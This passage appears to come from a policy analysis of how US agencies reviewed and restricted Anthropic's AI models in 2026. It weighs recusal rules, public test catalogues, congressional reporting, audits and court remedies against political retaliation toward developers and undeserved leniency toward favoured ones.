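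On a strict reading, Carson's recusal rule would have required CAISI's reviewers in June to withdraw from every review of an Anthropic model while the company's lawsuit continued. Judge Lin's ruling lists Commerce, CAISI's parent department, among the agencies that Anthropic sued in March. Lutnick could still have signed the export order, because he was using a different power. A developer could also use the rule to get rid of reviewers it disliked by suing their department. The rule needs to cover the official who makes the final decision and name a qualified replacement in advance.

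Independent experts could have told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no way to access a deployed model, which the government eventually accepted in court. But Hegseth had already called the company's position "incompatible with American principles", and a technical report would not have settled that disagreement. In June, experts could have tried the reported jailbreak on Fable 5 and tested GPT-5.5 for similar weaknesses. If they had found both models equally vulnerable, Lutnick would have had to justify restricting only one. This would have helped only if he had waited for their findings, or at least reconsidered the order within a few days of receiving them.

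A public catalogue of methods and findings would have been irrelevant to the designation, since the Pentagon did not base it on a safety test. The catalogue could have helped readers compare the two companies' models in June. But Carson allowed officials to leave out dangerous material, and they might have used that exception to withhold the jailbreak findings. The reported instruction to CAISI shows how easily an administration can stop publication when no law requires it.

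Reporting to Congress did not prevent the designation. Section 3252 requires the defence secretary to notify congressional committees when he excludes a supplier, and Hegseth did so. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that his letters did not describe any less severe measures that the Pentagon had considered. An annual report on the June order would have arrived long after Commerce lifted it. A prompt classified report might have answered some of the senators' questions, but Congress would still have needed to pass a law to overrule Commerce.

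Audits by the Government Accountability Office would also have come too late. The export order lasted 18 days, and a serious audit takes months. Over several years, auditors could find that one developer always waited longer than its rivals. That might make officials more careful, but the developer would already have lost sales.

Anthropic got its quickest help from a court, where Lin blocked the government's actions 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them. Carson's May letter gave developers no such remedy. If the June order had been subject to the 72-hour limit in ARI's August plan, Commerce would have had to go to court by June 15 and show substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A narrow jailbreak might not have been enough. But the administration used export law, so Congress would have to prevent officials from avoiding the limit by using a different power.

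Carson's condition could also make retaliation harder to prove. In the Pentagon case, Lin could read angry social media posts, a dated memo and emails that contradicted it. A reviewer who wanted to punish a developer could ask for another round of tests without revealing the motive. Without a deadline or a standard for passing, the developer would struggle to show that the delay was political. Companies may also become reluctant to complain. Lyskawa (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* that the September ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

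### Favoured and indispensable suppliers

Officials might also clear a dangerous model because they like its developer or need its product. The government's dealings with Anthropic show how strong that need can be. At the Pentagon, Michael was still trying to reach a deal after calling the company an unacceptable national security threat, and in April the White House was discussing how to work with it on Mythos. Officials who wanted a product that badly from a company they had publicly condemned might overlook many safety problems in a model from a company they liked.

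The NSA has a conflict of interest under the voluntary framework, because its director decides which models are covered while the agency was reportedly using Mythos. A delay could keep the agency's own staff from getting a tool they wanted. Carson's recusal rule would not apply, because it covers disputes with a developer but not use of the developer's models. The rule should also cover officials whose agencies depend on the model under review, though the government might then have trouble finding qualified reviewers who do not use any frontier models.

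Undeserved leniency is harder to detect than undeserved punishment. A developer that loses its contracts can sue, as Anthropic did, but one that is approved too easily has no reason to complain. Its competitors might object if they knew the test results. The public would probably learn of the mistake only after someone had used the model to cause harm.

Carson's safeguards are more useful against this danger. A public catalogue could show that reviewers had cleared a favoured developer's model despite worse results than a model they had refused, and auditors could compare the files. Tillipman would also divide the work. CAISI would set common standards and several accredited outside groups would run the tests, so a developer could not get an easy result by winning over a single office. Officials could still overrule the testers, but they would know that others had seen the results.
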